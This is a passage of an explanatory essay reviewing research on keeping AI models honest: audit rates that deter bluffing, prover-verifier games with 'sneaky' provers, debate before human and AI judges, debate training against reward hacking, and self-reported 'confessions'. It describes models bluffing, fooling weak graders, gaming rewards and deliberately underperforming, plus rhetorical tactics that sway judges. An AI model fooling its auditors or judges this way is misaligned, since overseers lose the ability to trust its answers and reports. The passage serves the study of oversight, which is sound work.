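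A language model can learn to bluff without working any of this out. During training it produces many answers, and the training procedure makes the kinds that earn more reward more likely. Training therefore favors bluffing if bluffs earn more reward on average than admissions of ignorance. An audit changes the model only if the result is used in training. If a pharmacists' association catches a bluff after release, the model will bluff just as often the next day. The bad publicity may or may not lead the developer to retrain it. The model also has to admit ignorance occasionally during training, or there will be no admissions to reward.

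The audits must also be hard to predict. If audited questions look different from ordinary ones, training can produce a system that is honest on audited questions but bluffs on others. The o3 results make this a practical concern. Auditing a random sample of answers from ordinary use would help.

If auditors check a share a of answers but catch only a share d of the bluffs among them, a bluff earns an average reward of 1 − 10ad. If they catch half, they have to check more than 20% of answers to deter bluffing. If they catch fewer than one in ten, bluffing is rewarded on average even if they check everything. Training also tends to lower d because it reinforces the bluffs that get past the auditor. In Wen and colleagues' study, for example, evaluators checked every output they saw, but missed many more of the wrong ones after the model was trained.

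An audit that works at the start of training may therefore fail by the end, unless the auditor improves too or gets help.

### Training a model to convince a weaker checker

Prover-verifier games improve the auditor and the system together. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) used grade-school maths problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger model, the prover, then earned reward for writing solutions that convinced the verifier. These solutions had to be correct when the prover played a helpful role and incorrect when it played a sneaky one. The researchers then trained a new verifier on solutions from all the rounds so far and repeated the process.

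Each new verifier had seen the best fakes from earlier rounds, so convincing fakes became harder to produce. Kirchner and colleagues measured this by training fresh sneaky provers and counting the steps they needed to fool the verifier. The number generally rose from round to round. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, none of the fresh provers after the first round fooled it within 8,000 steps. This is very close to Spence's condition, with the difficulty of faking measured in training steps.

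The benefit carried over to people, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training rewarded only right answers, the prover's solutions became hard to judge and eventually almost unintelligible. With prover-verifier training, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. But they became worse at judging the sneaky ones, though that result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

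The method reduces accuracy, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. The model trained to be checkable solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for one trained only to be right. Training went badly when the verifier was too small, at a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, or as large as the prover. The method also needs problems with known answers, which exist for many questions about medicines but not for whether Dave should choose chemotherapy.

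Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the legibility tax by training one model only to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check. The second model is rewarded for being convincing when the solver was right and penalized for it when the solver was wrong. The solver got 57.0% of problems right and the rewritten solutions were correct for 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained in roughly the original way.

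The models were small, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check. A rewritten solution is also a post-hoc explanation, not a record of how the solver found the answer.

### Two models arguing before a judge

An auditor who can't find a mistake alone might recognise it once someone points it out. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. If the winner earns the reward, each side gains by exposing the other's false claims, so a wrong answer should be harder to defend. In some experiments, users saw two-sided explanations that lacked this incentive, because the model that wrote both sides wasn't rewarded for winning.

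The newest evidence on human judges is fairly encouraging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic, and about half started with a mistaken belief about it. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve. Weighting and combining several people's votes worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

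A verdict that is right 57.6% of the time is weak evidence. If it is equally reliable whichever statement is true, its likelihood ratio is about 1.4, and the weighted vote's is about 1.9. With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Debate also rewards good rhetoric, which is almost as easy to use for the wrong side as for the right one. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, technical jargon, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. These tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The effect may be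 smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. They also didn't test debates in which both sides use such tactics, where the effects might cancel out or the judge might find the evidence harder to follow.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when debate helps an AI judge. A strong model answered programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. In three of five model pairings, the judge accepted 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers with the critic than when it was given only the answering model's own defence, and it rejected about as many right answers.

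In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge mostly summarised the criticism without checking it. With only five pairings, it's hard to separate these two causes. A single critique produced almost all the improvement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

The pressure to win approval arises when debaters are trained on the judge's verdicts, which these experiments did not do. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model played both a solver of maths problems and a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model acted as judge, and its verdicts supplied the reward. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results.

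Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy rose and then fell, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. With a critic, the judge could tell them apart for much longer. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, while training on the known answers reached 77.3%. It was more useful that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

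Training the critic caused other problems. In early trials it won almost every argument by writing at great length, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. That fixed the problem but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Late in training, the critic rarely confirmed that a solution was right, even when prompted to confirm correct ones, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. When a critic objects to almost every solution, only the content of its objections can help the judge, as with two-sided explanations.

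### Rewarding admissions separately

Another approach is to reward honesty separately from the task. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers describe training a model to write a report after each answer, listing what the answer should have achieved and whether it did. The reward for the report depends only on its honesty, and admitting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. If the patient's system claimed to have read a leaflet it never opened, it could receive more reward for admitting this in the report, without losing any reward it got for the claim.

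Barak and colleagues allow that the judge of these reports may be easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a program that doesn't work. Trying to fool the grader then earns more reward on average. A false report might also fool its judge half the time, but the model can easily show how it cheated. If the judge accepts such an admission more than half the time, honesty earns more reward in the report, even though cheating earned more in the task. This meets the condition from signalling theory by making the truth easy to prove, although a lie is no harder to write.

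They tested the idea with writing tasks that set the number of words in each sentence, using a judge that was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to write answers that looked compliant to the judge, which missed a growing share of the violations. The same judge also graded the model's reports, yet the reports on answers that broke the rules became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted the failure nearly 100% of the time. A report that pointed out one sentence of the wrong length was much easier for the judge to check.

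In later tests on other kinds of misbehaviour, training generally made the model more likely to admit a failure outright, where before it had often said it was unsure. Results varied between tests, and admissions seemed to become less clear in one test of deliberately doing badly to avoid a consequence. The reports can also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about, which a reasoning trace might reveal. When the researchers compared reports and traces for monitoring a model, the traces were often more useful, though many of those tests examined the influence of hints rather than wrongdoing.

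The separation of rewards could also fail in a commercial product. If users saw the admissions and rated the accompanying answers lower, and the developer trained on those ratings, training would again penalize the system for admitting faults. The developer would have to keep those ratings out of the reward for the report.

Admissions are also least reliable for ordinary mistakes. Barak and colleagues found that models more often failed to report a fault when they were confused than when they had broken a rule on purpose. An honest report could warn the patient if her system invented a leaflet, but if it misunderstood a real one, she might get a wrong answer and a sincere report that nothing went wrong.
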